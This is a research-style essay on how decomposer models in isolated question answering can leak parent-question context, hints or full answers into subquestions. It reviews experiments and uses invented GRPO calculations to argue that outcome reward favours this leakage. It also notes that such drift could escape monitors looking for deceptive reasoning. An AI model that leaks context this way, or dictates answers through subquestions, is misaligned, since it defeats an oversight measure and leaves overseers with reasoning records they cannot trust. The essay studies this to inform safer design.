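# Context leakage in subquestions when decomposers are trained on final answers

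## How isolated question answering works and what it is for

In isolated question answering, language models solve a problem in pieces. One model reads the whole problem and writes smaller questions. Each question is then answered by a separate model instance that is given only that question. A final step combines the answers into an answer to the original problem.

The decomposer is the model that reads the whole problem, called the parent question, and writes the subquestions. An executor is a model instance that answers one subquestion. Isolation is the rule that an executor is given only its subquestion, not the parent question or the other subquestions. The same underlying model can fill every role, and an executor is separate because it starts with a fresh context. A model's context is the text it has available when it writes its answer.

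Commercial agent software already works in much the same way. In Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models, a main agent can pass jobs to subagents. A subagent ordinarily starts without the main agent's conversation, and the only content it receives from the main agent is a prompt written for it. The documentation therefore advises developers to include in that prompt any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions the subagent needs. (The alternative, a "fork", copies the whole conversation.) The aim is mostly to let a subagent read dozens of files without filling up the main agent's context, so it matters little if the prompt contains more than the subagent needs.

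Context leakage is a problem for people who use isolation to keep a model's reasoning honest. An executor can learn about the parent question only from what the decomposer writes in the subquestion. The executor needs some of this context, because the subquestion would otherwise be ambiguous or unanswerable. Anything more is surplus context, and context leakage occurs when the wording of a subquestion passes surplus context to its executor. In the extreme case, the decomposer pastes the entire parent question into every subquestion. Each executor then knows everything that isolation should have kept from it, even though the software still opens a fresh context each time.

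### Rewarding the answer or supervising the steps

How a decomposer words its questions depends in part on what its training rewarded. Ought (2022), a non-profit that worked on breaking reasoning into small steps, described a spectrum of training methods. At one end, developers optimise a whole system on its results. Here that means using an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. At the other end, people work out what each piece of the job should be and give demonstrations or feedback on that piece alone.

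Ought illustrates the difference between outcome-based and process-based systems with question answering. In the outcome-based example, a single network learns to map questions to answers. In the process-based example, one network writes web searches, another extracts relevant passages and a third summarises, and each learns its job from human examples or feedback. Ought places WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, between the two, because people chose the steps but the network learned whichever search queries led to highly rated final answers. A decomposer trained on outcome reward is a similar mix, because people fix the division of labour but the reward for the final result shapes the messages that pass between the parts.

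Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric, but objected that it "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example was MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of the world, but because training only required the three to work well together, that network need not represent anything a person could interpret. The objection is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it concerns neural networks that pass numbers to each other. Subquestions are in plain English, which should make changes in meaning easier to spot. But training puts the same pressure on them, because an executor that knows more of the problem can often give a more useful answer.

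Developers train orchestrating models on final results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Puppeteer, a 2025 system in which a central model learns from the team's outcome alone while the sub-agents stay frozen. The central model learns only which sub-agent should go next, so it has less room to leak context than a model that writes questions. The orchestrator in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has much more room. For each new sub-agent, it writes a subgoal, selects working context, and sets the tools and budget. Its training combines a reward at the end of the task with feedback from each sub-agent as it finishes. Passing on extra context is part of this design, so it breaks no rule. It becomes a problem when this kind of reward is used in a system meant to keep that context out.

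### Factored decomposition, stage by stage

The standard early experiment with isolated executors is from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted a model's stated reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In chain of thought, the usual approach, a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Earlier work had found that such reasoning often omits things that swayed the answer, such as a user's remark about which option looked right. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used factored decomposition instead.

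First, the decomposer receives a multiple-choice question and lists subquestions. A later subquestion can contain a placeholder for an earlier answer. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's record points scorer. The subquestions are, in order, who holds the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is.

The system then gives the model every subquestion that has no unfilled placeholder, each in a fresh context. The executor is instructed to reply "Unknown" if it lacks the context to answer and can't make a reasonable guess.

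The answers go back to the decomposer, which revises the remaining questions, so that the second one becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" It may copy, drop or edit each remaining question. Asking and revising alternate until the decomposer signals that it has enough information. The decomposer fills in the answers itself, with the parent question still in its context, and each round gives it another chance to reword the questions an executor receives next.

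In the last stage, recomposition, the model gets the parent question again along with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option. It is instructed to defer to the subanswers. Isolation therefore applies only to the executors, because the decomposer and the recomposing model both read the full parent question, including any hint it contains.

The instructions on wording encourage the decomposer to include more context. They warn that somebody else will solve each subquestion without seeing the original problem, forbid unexplained references such as "the teacher", and ask for relevant passages in full. In one worked example, the parent question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion repeats it word for word. In a sample of the model's output, the parent question is when to watch out for vampires, and the last subquestion combines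 the earlier answers and then asks the parent question again. Nobody had rewarded the model for doing so. Overlap with the parent question is therefore weak evidence of anything on its own, and a simple enough question contains nothing to remove.

### What the experiment found

Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from each of four test sets. HotpotQA questions require chaining several facts together (they kept only the yes/no ones), and StrategyQA questions have implicit reasoning steps. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers things people commonly get wrong. They used a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and tuned for helpfulness with human feedback. They prompted it with instructions and 14 worked examples, and kept the one of five samples that a model of human preferences scored highest. They did not train the decomposer on whether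 the final answers were correct, so these are results for a prompted decomposer.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a hybrid, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes subquestions and answers them all in one context. The table gives accuracy and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they planted something misleading in the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | User suggests a wrong answer | Every worked example has answer "A" | Average of the two changes |
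|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 | −1.2 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −29.1 | −2.8 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −9.2 | +2.1 | −3.6 |

Accuracy was about four points lower with isolation than with chain of thought, and it was lower on all four test sets. Worked examples with no written reasoning gave 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept roughly a third of chain of thought's gain over that baseline.

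In return, the model was less easily swayed. The overall figures, −3.6 points against −11.3, are averages over two tests. Giving every worked example the answer "A" barely changed the results of any of the three methods, and the researchers suspect that the gain of 2.1 points is noise. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the other test, in which the user names a wrong option as the likely answer.

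Chain-of-thought decomposition, in the middle row, also uses subquestions but doesn't isolate them, and it did worse than plain chain of thought when the user suggested a wrong answer. Splitting up the question evidently gave no protection by itself. The prompts differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is decent evidence that the protection came from the separate contexts.

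Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected misleading features of the input to lose influence "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". In the samples of reasoning they read, the model never mentioned the user's suggestion, so this condition seems to have held, at least on the surface. Accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. The suggestion could still have influenced the answer through the decomposer, which read it before writing the subquestions, or through the recomposing model, which read it before choosing an option. The experiment doesn't separate the two. A decomposer that wrote the suggestion into its subquestions would also expose the executors to it, which isolation is meant to prevent. The −3.6 comes from a decomposer with no particular incentive to break the condition, so it is poor evidence about one whose training has supplied that incentive.

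Less influence from the prompt may just mean that information was lost during decomposition. In a side experiment, users described themselves and their views, then asked a question of opinion. A model that ignored the user would disagree about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of answers under factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers did not count the higher rate as greater faithfulness, because they thought the decomposer had more likely failed to phrase its questions so that the user's views could affect the answers.

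### Reasons for keeping executors apart

The most basic reason to answer subquestions in isolation is that a person can check the steps one at a time. If an executor saw only a question about a date, a checker who sees the same question has all the information the executor was given. Checking steps is only worthwhile if the final answer depends on them. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted a mistake in one step of the reasoning, the final answer changed on 33.6% of questions with factored decomposition, against 9.6% with chain of thought.

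Ought described the idea before these experiments, in a 2018 talk on factored cognition, a research programme to study how much a group can work out when each member has only minimal context. A person receives a question in a workspace, with a notepad and a short time limit, say 15 minutes. They can answer it or ask subquestions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, so no unrecorded understanding can build up over time. The long-run plan was to train models to imitate these small steps, choosing the ones that people would endorse on reflection. Any bad result would then have to come from a chain of steps that people had approved, which Ought called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. Similarly, a way of splitting up a task is called an endorsed decomposition when the task's overseers have approved it.

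The talk also covered how much information a question should contain. Most of its examples were a sentence or two long. Ought thought such short messages make automation easier and prevent one class of security weakness, but guessed that the right amount of information was at least slightly higher. For large objects, it proposed pointers, so that a question could refer to a whole book and the person answering could open the parts they wanted.

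Ought (2020) then tried a version of this with people. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations in rebuttal. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the claim counted as false.

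Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). Only one of the 11 claims it accepted was false, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data. Under two other settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

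Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to them as "kids" and "brats", but the rest of the review shows that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The facts that would have corrected the judges were scattered through the review, and no short quotation captured them. This evidence is about people in the executor's position, with no machine learning involved. But a model given only one sentence faces the same difficulty, so isolation makes some steps harder to get right, although it makes steps easier to inspect.

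The case for isolation as protection against hidden influences has grown somewhat weaker with newer models. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, re-implemented factored decomposition on three open models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. Their main score is a correlation that is high when the details that move a model's answer are also the ones its explanation credits. Factored decomposition raised it from 0.780 to 0.825 on Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 on Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.622 to 0.717 on Gemma-4-12B. The uncertainty intervals overlap in all three cases, so the gains may not be real. For Qwen3.5-27B, they also counted 12 details that swayed the answer under plain prompting but went largely uncredited, and factored decomposition did not reduce that number. They attribute this to the model still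 seeing the full input when it chooses its subquestions. These decomposers too were prompted, not trained on final answers.

Isolation is also unlikely to make a strong model more accurate. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the decomposer with fixed sets of subquestions that they had checked by hand. They put each subquestion to the model as a separate lookup, without the parent question. On one test set, Qwen2.5-72B gained 29.3 points over answering directly. GPT-5.1 gained 2.4 points on that set and lost between 3.0 and 7.8 on the other five. So even with a correct decomposition, a capable model tended to do slightly better when it saw the whole question.

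Madhwal and colleagues instead found that isolation is useful for checking a model's direct answers. When a strong model's direct answer differed from the one it reached through subquestions, the direct answer was very often wrong. Presumably this works because the two methods are different. An executor that has read the parent question is partly answering it directly again, so its agreement with the direct answer should count for less.

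### One question in four wordings

As an illustration not used in any experiment, suppose someone asks, "Did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open before the Brooklyn Bridge in New York? I think it did." Answering requires the opening date of each bridge, and the asker has already suggested an answer. Here are four ways a decomposer could write the first subquestion.

| Version | First subquestion |
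|---|---|
| Clean | In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open? |
| With background | In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open? The date is for a comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge in New York. |
| With a hint | In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open? It was probably before 1883. |
| Full copy | Somebody asks: "Did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open before the Brooklyn Bridge in New York? I think it did." As a first step, in what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge open? |

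The right answer to the parent question is no, because the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and the present Tay bridge in 1887. An earlier Tay bridge opened in 1878 and collapsed the following year, so even the clean version has to keep the word "present".

The background sentence tells the executor what the date is for without favouring either outcome, but the hint favours one. The hint combines the asker's guess with the decomposer's own knowledge of when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, so an executor that vaguely remembers both Tay bridges may choose 1878 because it fits. The final step would then compare 1878 with 1883 and answer yes, and a reader of the record would see two separate lookups that seem to support the asker. An executor given the full copy could answer the parent question itself and then report whichever year matches its answer.

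Had the asker's guess been right, the same hint would have nudged an unsure executor towards the correct year.

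## How much context a subquestion needs

Separating needed context from surplus means deciding which words of a subquestion an executor could do without. Researchers have studied a very similar problem in rewriting sentences so that they can be understood without the surrounding text.

### Making a sentence stand alone

In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to rewrite single sentences from Wikipedia so that a reader could understand them without the article. A valid rewrite also has to keep the sentence's truth-conditional meaning, so that the same facts would make it true or false.

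This definition leaves out what a reader would infer. In their example, Susan asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies that their best result so far was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite of Jon's reply has to name the team and the tournament, but it doesn't have to convey that Croatia has never won, even though that answers Susan's question. Similarly, the executor of a subquestion needs to know which bridge the question is about, but not what the asker will do with the date.

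In a training set of 11,290 sentences, annotators edited 60%, left 31% unchanged and judged that minor edits could not make the other 9% stand alone. Many edits supplied something missing, such as a name in place of "she". But in a sample of 200 examples, about 10% contained background the sentence didn't need, such as "an English naturalist and biologist" after Charles Darwin's name. Evidently, people add unneeded context even when they are only trying to be clear. They also disagree about how much to add. One annotator changed "the competition" to "the American Baking Competition", and another added that it was a reality television series.

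These were easy cases, since Choi and colleagues found in a pilot study that newspaper and literary text was much harder to rewrite than encyclopedia text, which is written for readers with little background knowledge. A step in a legal or programming problem is probably more like the newspaper and literary text.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) studied how much context to add to a claim in fact-checking, where software breaks a model's answer into short claims and compares each one with documents. One claim is that Ann Jansson won an athletics medal in 1986. A checker could match it to evidence about another person of that name, so the claim needs the words "the Swedish footballer". Her birth date and club would also identify her, but the checker would then have to verify those details, and few documents mention them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore require a claim to be unambiguous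 on its own, and they prefer the unambiguous wording that the most documents fully support.

For subquestions, the natural counterpart of the second criterion is to choose the unambiguous wording that reveals the least about the parent question. Keeping the wording short is not enough to ensure this. "The Tay Rail Bridge that opened after the Brooklyn Bridge" identifies the right bridge as reliably as "the present Tay Rail Bridge", but it also reveals the parent question's comparison and the result.

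Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often a model adds too much information to a claim. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite claims from ChatGPT's answers under two prompts, one stricter about adding new information. When a rewrite included an extra fact, they generated an article that supported the rest of the answer but not that fact. The addition changed 13.4% of all claims from supported to unsupported under the looser prompt and 3.9% under the stricter one. They read these cases and judged that the rewrite contained too much in 72.5% of those from the looser prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one, or roughly 10% and 2% of all claims.

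The rewriter was a prompted model that wasn't rewarded for extra detail, so the experiment can't show how outcome reward affects a decomposer. It does suggest that an untrained decomposer would also include some surplus context, and that the amount would depend heavily on its instructions. Measuring what training added therefore requires a reference decomposer that has the same instructions but wasn't trained on outcome reward.

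### Testing a subquestion by deletion

This work suggests testing whether a subquestion needs a phrase by deleting it and checking that the subquestion still has one meaning and can still be answered. The clean version was "In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open?" Without "present", two bridges fit the description. Without "Rail", the question could also refer to the Tay Road Bridge, which opened in 1966. Both words are therefore needed context. The sentence about a comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge and the hint about 1883 are surplus, because the question is just as clear without them.

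Deleting "in Scotland" changes nothing either, yet the phrase reveals almost nothing about the parent question to an executor. The test is therefore better at showing that a phrase is needed than at showing that it leaks context. Someone still has to check what an unnecessary phrase reveals.

The order of deletion can matter too. If a subquestion contains both "present" and "the one built after the 1879 collapse", a tester can delete either phrase but not both. The tester therefore has to keep each successful deletion in place when trying the next.

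The purpose of a question also affects what counts as a good answer. Years are enough to put the two bridges in order because 1883 and 1887 differ. If both bridges had opened in 1883, the executor would have to supply a month or a day as well. The decomposer could explain that it is comparing two bridges, or it could ask for the full date. It can convey much of what an executor needs from the purpose in this second way, by specifying the units, the period or the sense of a word. Open-ended jobs are harder to specify. "Find anything odd in these accounts" is a poor instruction to somebody who doesn't know why the accounts are under suspicion.

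Some steps also cannot be isolated from the parent question by careful wording. An executor judging whether two contract clauses conflict has to read both, and if the parent question is about those clauses, that context is most of the parent question. Ought's judges of film reviews, by contrast, needed context that was too scattered to quote. In such cases, the decomposer can look for another way to split the problem, or its overseers can accept that the step will not be isolated.

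### Kinds of surplus context

Surplus context varies in what it lets an executor do. The additions in this table are further illustrations based on the Tay bridge question.

| Kind | Addition to the subquestion | What an executor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | "The date is for a comparison of two bridges." | Choose a suitable level of precision, or settle for a date that seems good enough |
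| Constraint on the final answer | "The final answer has to be yes or no." | Treat a rough date as sufficient. Given a list of options, it could reject any subanswer that leads to none of them |
| Result of another subquestion | "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883." | Work out what each possible date would imply, and lean towards one |
| The decomposer's guess | "I think it was 1878." | Repeat the guess without checking it |
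| The full problem | The parent question, word for word | Answer the parent question directly and report a matching year |

How much context a subquestion reveals is a poor guide to how much harm it does. "I think it was 1878" doesn't mention Brooklyn or a comparison, but it could damage the answer more than openly stating the subquestion's purpose would.

A subquestion sometimes needs the answer to an earlier one as context. For example, the decomposer could write "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" only by filling in an earlier answer. Filling in answers can even hide the parent question. The next subquestion in that chain is about a named woman's maiden name and doesn't mention the basketball record in the parent question.

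Several of these kinds appear in a log published in *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In their system, an orchestrator delegates all the work, creating a sub-agent for each job by filling in four fields: an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. The orchestrator in this log was prompted, with no training on final answers. Its task was to count how many figures in a set of twelve zodiac animals, from a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, have a visible hand.

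The first sub-agent received nearly the whole problem, from identifying the exhibition to giving the final count. It also received the orchestrator's incorrect guess at the catalogue numbers. The sub-agent reported that those numbers belonged to unrelated works, and the orchestrator told the next sub-agent not to use them. Later, one sub-agent found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the next. The system reached the right answer, 11, on its tenth attempt.

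The wrong guess did limited harm because the sub-agent could look the objects up. An executor answering from memory couldn't check the guess that way. The remark about the snake saved work, but if the next sub-agent had agreed with it, that agreement would have been weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a sub-agent that hadn't seen the remark.

A decomposer that has already worked out most of the problem has more guesses to pass on. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a failure developers often run into, where a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a verifiable decomposition.

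### Harmless questions that add up

Subquestions can together reveal the parent question even if each one passes the deletion test. An executor that is asked when the Tay Bridge opened and when the Brooklyn Bridge opened can guess that the parent question compares them, but it can't tell whether the comparison is about the order or the gap in years. If it is also asked "Is 1887 earlier than 1883?", it can infer nearly everything except the asker's guess.

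This is why isolation covers the other subquestions too, and why a limit on surplus context has to apply to everything one executor sees. Reusing executors makes this easy to get wrong. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MS-Eval*, a benchmark of how well agents delegate office and research tasks, and they instruct the main agent to prefer resuming a sub-agent that already has relevant context. This avoids repeated work, but one sub-agent gradually accumulates the pieces of the parent task.

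### The case for telling executors more

Current practice favours prompts with plenty of context. MS-Eval's instructions tell the main agent to write a "comprehensive and self-contained" prompt that covers motivation and rationale, background, constraints, deliverables and acceptance criteria. The benchmark's model plan for one task, a literature survey, requires each sub-agent to receive the exact title and identifier of its paper, never a bare reference such as "paper row 3". The sub-agent needs the title and identifier, but the motivation and rationale, which the instructions deliberately request, are mostly surplus.

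Nobody can foresee every choice in a long job, and a sub-agent that knows the job's purpose can often choose sensibly without asking. It can also notice that an instruction is mistaken, or that an innocent-looking job is part of something harmful.

Leaving out necessary context also tends to do more harm than including unnecessary context. An executor that hasn't been told there were two Tay rail bridges may confidently return 1878, and nobody will find out that the subquestion was missing a word. An unnecessary sentence usually adds only a few tokens. If the only goal is a correct result, a decomposer that can't predict which omissions will matter should include more context than seems necessary.

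Ruan and colleagues tested part of this on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, changing only the context field. The system scored 86% with the field empty, 84% with the orchestrator's entire context copied in, and 96% with context that the orchestrator had selected. Their scores by difficulty level give slightly different totals of 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, selected context led by only four to six questions.

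The prompt for their GAIA sub-agents has a separate slot for the original question, and the researchers kept the prompt the same in all three conditions. So even the sub-agents with "no context" apparently saw the original question. The gain came from passing on relevant findings from earlier attempts, and the experiment can't show what a sub-agent gains from knowing the original question.

MS-Eval compares ways of deciding when to delegate and to whom, but it gives the same advice on wording throughout, so it doesn't fill the gap. Its results do show that delegation can lower task completion even with comprehensive prompts. Most of the six open-weight models completed more tasks when they could delegate, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 completed fewer than when working alone. Over half of all cases where delegation turned a success into a failure came from a sub-agent's error that carried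 through to the result.

When accuracy is the only aim, the better evidence for giving executors more context is that isolating subquestions lowered accuracy in question answering.

### What executors gain from seeing less

Even developers who care only about results don't want to give a subquestion all the available context. Zhu and colleagues argue that the proportion of relevant material in a model's context is what matters, because models use information less well when it is buried in a long text.

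*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system designed to address this problem. It stores a long prompt outside the model's context, and the model writes code that splits the prompt into pieces and calls a model on each. On OOLONG, a test that requires labelling and counting many short items, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read everything at once and 56.0 when it could send pieces to the smaller GPT-5 mini. It scored 36.0 with the same coding environment but without those calls, so the improvement came from the calls. But these prompts were about 131,000 tokens long, and a subquestion with one unnecessary sentence doesn't have this problem.

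In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding irrelevant text changes what a model learns, apart from shortening the context. They trained small six-layer Transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. The chain-of-thought model read the full record of each calculation, while the recursive model handled each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. Both trained on the same calculations and predicted the same next tokens, so they differed only in the text they could see.

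Yang and colleagues start from the idea that learning favours simple rules that fit the training data. If text outside a subproblem happens to predict its answer, the simplest rule may use that text and ignore the subproblem. They call this a shortcut.

They write x for the complete record and Π(x) for the part that belongs to the current subproblem. The correct answer depends only on that part, so it equals g(Π(x)) for some rule g. They prove that if a rule reading all of x fits the training data and is shorter than every rule that fits it while reading only Π(x), then the shorter rule must fail on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem is presented alone. Otherwise it would also fit the data while reading only Π(x), and so could not be shorter than every rule that does.

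A model that sees only the subproblem can't fail in this way, because it gives the same answer wherever the subproblem appears. The guarantee covers only subproblems that were in the training data.

The learners performed similarly when the test expressions resembled the training ones, although the recursive learner needed fewer examples to reach that level. A gap in performance appeared when Yang and colleagues trained the learners on records of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

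| Length of test record, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit would give about 10% accuracy. The recursive learner's accuracy fell in the last row because some of the subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

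To find out whether shortcuts explained such failures, the researchers planted six signals that matched the right answer during training but not in the test. All six were visible in the complete record but hidden from the recursive learner. One was a value from deep inside the calculation that always equalled the final answer during training. When it no longer did, the chain-of-thought learner was right 7.0% of the time and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive learner was right 87.3% of the time. Across all six signals, accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7% for chain of thought and from 86.0% to 99.7% for the recursive learner.

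The planted value resembles a decomposer's guess in a subquestion. If the guesses are usually right in training, an executor trained on them can learn to repeat them, and tests on similar problems wouldn't reveal this. But this evidence comes from a comparable pair of models rather than from decomposers. A fixed procedure split the arithmetic, so every subproblem was complete and none contained a hint. The models were also tiny and trained from scratch. If developers train only the decomposer and leave a large executor unchanged, the executor can't learn a new shortcut this way, although it may still defer to a hint.

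### When surplus context is a fault

If the aim is a finished piece of work, such as a repaired program, it is good practice to explain the purpose and pass on relevant findings. The main limits on this context are length and relevance, and the decomposer should label any guesses it includes.

Extra context is a problem when people want to use the subanswers as evidence, for instance to check a direct answer. If the executor has seen the user's suggestion, the expected result or the full problem, its answers no longer provide that evidence, even if they become more accurate. A statement of purpose alone is less serious, and overseers might reasonably allow it in an endorsed decomposition while forbidding expected values. Developers who train executors for use on unfamiliar problems have a separate reason to keep hints out of the training questions.

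One system can have both aims at different steps. In the museum task, a sub-agent searching for the zodiac figures needed the name of the exhibition and a list of the dead ends so far. A sub-agent checking the snake needed only a photograph and the question of whether a hand was visible.

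## Why rewarding final answers favours fuller subquestions

Under outcome reward, a correct answer receives the same reward whether the subquestions contained only the context they needed or the entire parent question. If extra context makes correct answers more common, training will favour wording that includes it. This sometimes improves the subquestions. A decomposer that omits the word "present" when asking about the Tay Rail Bridge loses reward each time an executor replies 1878, so it learns to include the word. But it also gets more reward for adding an unneeded hint about 1883 if such hints tend to produce correct answers.

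### Why an ideal executor can only gain

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision that might depend on it. The easiest part of his result is enough here. Suppose one executor reads the clean subquestion, Q, and another reads Q plus some surplus context, Z. The second executor can always ignore Z and answer exactly as the first would. Its best achievable success rate is therefore at least as high:

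E[max P(a is right | Q, Z)] ≥ E[max P(a is right | Q)]

On each side, the executor chooses the answer a that is most likely to be right given what it has read. E is the average over the subquestions it might receive.

For example, suppose an executor must choose between two dates, and its guess is right 60% of the time. The decomposer adds hints that are right 80% of the time, independently of the executor's guess. An ideal executor would follow the hints and be right 80% of the time. If the hints were right only 55% of the time, it would keep its own guess and be right 60% of the time. In both cases, the hints don't lower its average accuracy, although a particular hint can still mislead it.

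The same reasoning applies to the whole system. Isolation rules out some messages, and lifting a restriction can't lower the best achievable rate of correct final answers. So if longer subquestions carry no penalty, a decomposer trained only on final answers never gains by withholding context. It may not lose anything either, since irrelevant context leaves the best achievable rate unchanged. The strength of the pressure to include context depends on how much real executors gain from it, which the theorem doesn't determine. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that isolation lowered accuracy by about four points with a prompted decomposer, which suggests that executors do gain.

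### How training turns the gain into a habit

Suppose a parent question needs three subquestions, and the final answer is right only if all three subanswers are. In this invented example, an executor answers each subquestion correctly with probability 0.80 if the wording is clean and 0.90 if it includes surplus context. If the errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability 0.80³ = 0.512 with clean wording and 0.90³ = 0.729 with surplus context.

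A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a decomposer, and their formula gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A surplus sentence in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the words that made the subquestion answerable.

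If a large batch of attempts is split evenly between clean and fuller wording, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6205 and the standard deviation is √(0.6205 × 0.3795), or about 0.485. The fuller wording then has an average advantage of (0.729 − 0.6205) / 0.485, or about +0.22, and the clean wording has one of about −0.22. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.11 and −0.11.

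The pressure continues as the mix changes:

| Share of attempts with fuller wording | Average advantage, fuller | Average advantage, clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.39 | −0.04 |
| 50% | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| 90% | +0.05 | −0.43 |

While fuller wording is rare, each example of it gets a large boost, and once it is common, each remaining clean attempt gets a large penalty. In this simple model, fuller wording keeps spreading until clean wording has almost disappeared. Real training is noisier because many clean attempts succeed and many fuller ones fail, so the tendency only emerges over many problems.

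The decomposer can learn the fuller wording one subquestion at a time. Adding surplus context to one of the three subquestions raises the success rate from 0.512 to 0.576. Adding it to a second raises the rate to 0.648, and to the third, 0.729. Each addition raises the rate slightly more than the one before, because the probabilities multiply. The relative gain is larger in longer chains. With ten subquestions, adding surplus context to all of them would raise the success rate from 0.107 to 0.349.

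This can happen without the decomposer intending to get around isolation, or even representing the rule. Its attempts only have to vary in how much context they include, as the prompted rewrites in Gunjal and Durrett's experiment already did. A search for signs of deceptive reasoning in a decomposer could therefore find nothing while its subquestions grew steadily fuller.

### When the decomposer can answer the question itself

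A decomposer that reasons before it writes may solve the parent question on its own. It can then put the results into the subquestions, so the executors only have to copy them. The system's success rate is then the decomposer's accuracy multiplied by the chance that the executors copy correctly.

Suppose the decomposer can solve 85% of the problems alone and the executors copy its answers almost perfectly. Dictating answers then succeeds about 85% of the time, more often than either wording in the example above. If half the attempts were dictated and half were clean, the dictated ones would have an average advantage of about +0.36. In an example Chen and colleagues give from one of their training variants, a complete solution, including the answer, appears in place of the subquestion.

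Whether dictation is worthwhile depends on how strong the decomposer is relative to the executor. A weak decomposer working with a strong executor has few good answers to pass on. Developers who want to save money may instead pair a strong decomposer with small, cheap executors, where dictation helps most. The record would still show a list of questions with matching answers, even though the decomposer did all of the reasoning before writing the first question.

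### What weakens the pressure

The argument assumes that executors use extra text well and that adding it carries no penalty. Real executors may do worse when they have more to read, and some subquestions are so easy that context can't improve the answer. Changing the invented accuracies shows how much the argument depends on these assumptions.

| Situation | Accuracy per subquestion, clean → fuller | Final success, clean → fuller | Average advantage of fuller wording in an even mix |
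|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text helps | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.512 → 0.729 | +0.22 |
| Executor is already reliable | 0.99 → 0.995 | 0.970 → 0.985 | +0.05 |
| Extra text distracts | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.512 → 0.475 | −0.04 |

In the last row, outcome reward favours the clean wording. This protects isolation only against text that makes the executor perform worse. A short hint that helps the executor will still become more common during training, even if pasting in the whole parent question would not.

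In the middle row, success rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but dividing by the small standard deviation keeps the advantage from shrinking in proportion. If every attempt in a group succeeds, however, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that group. This would happen in nearly half of groups of 32, the size that Chen and colleagues use.

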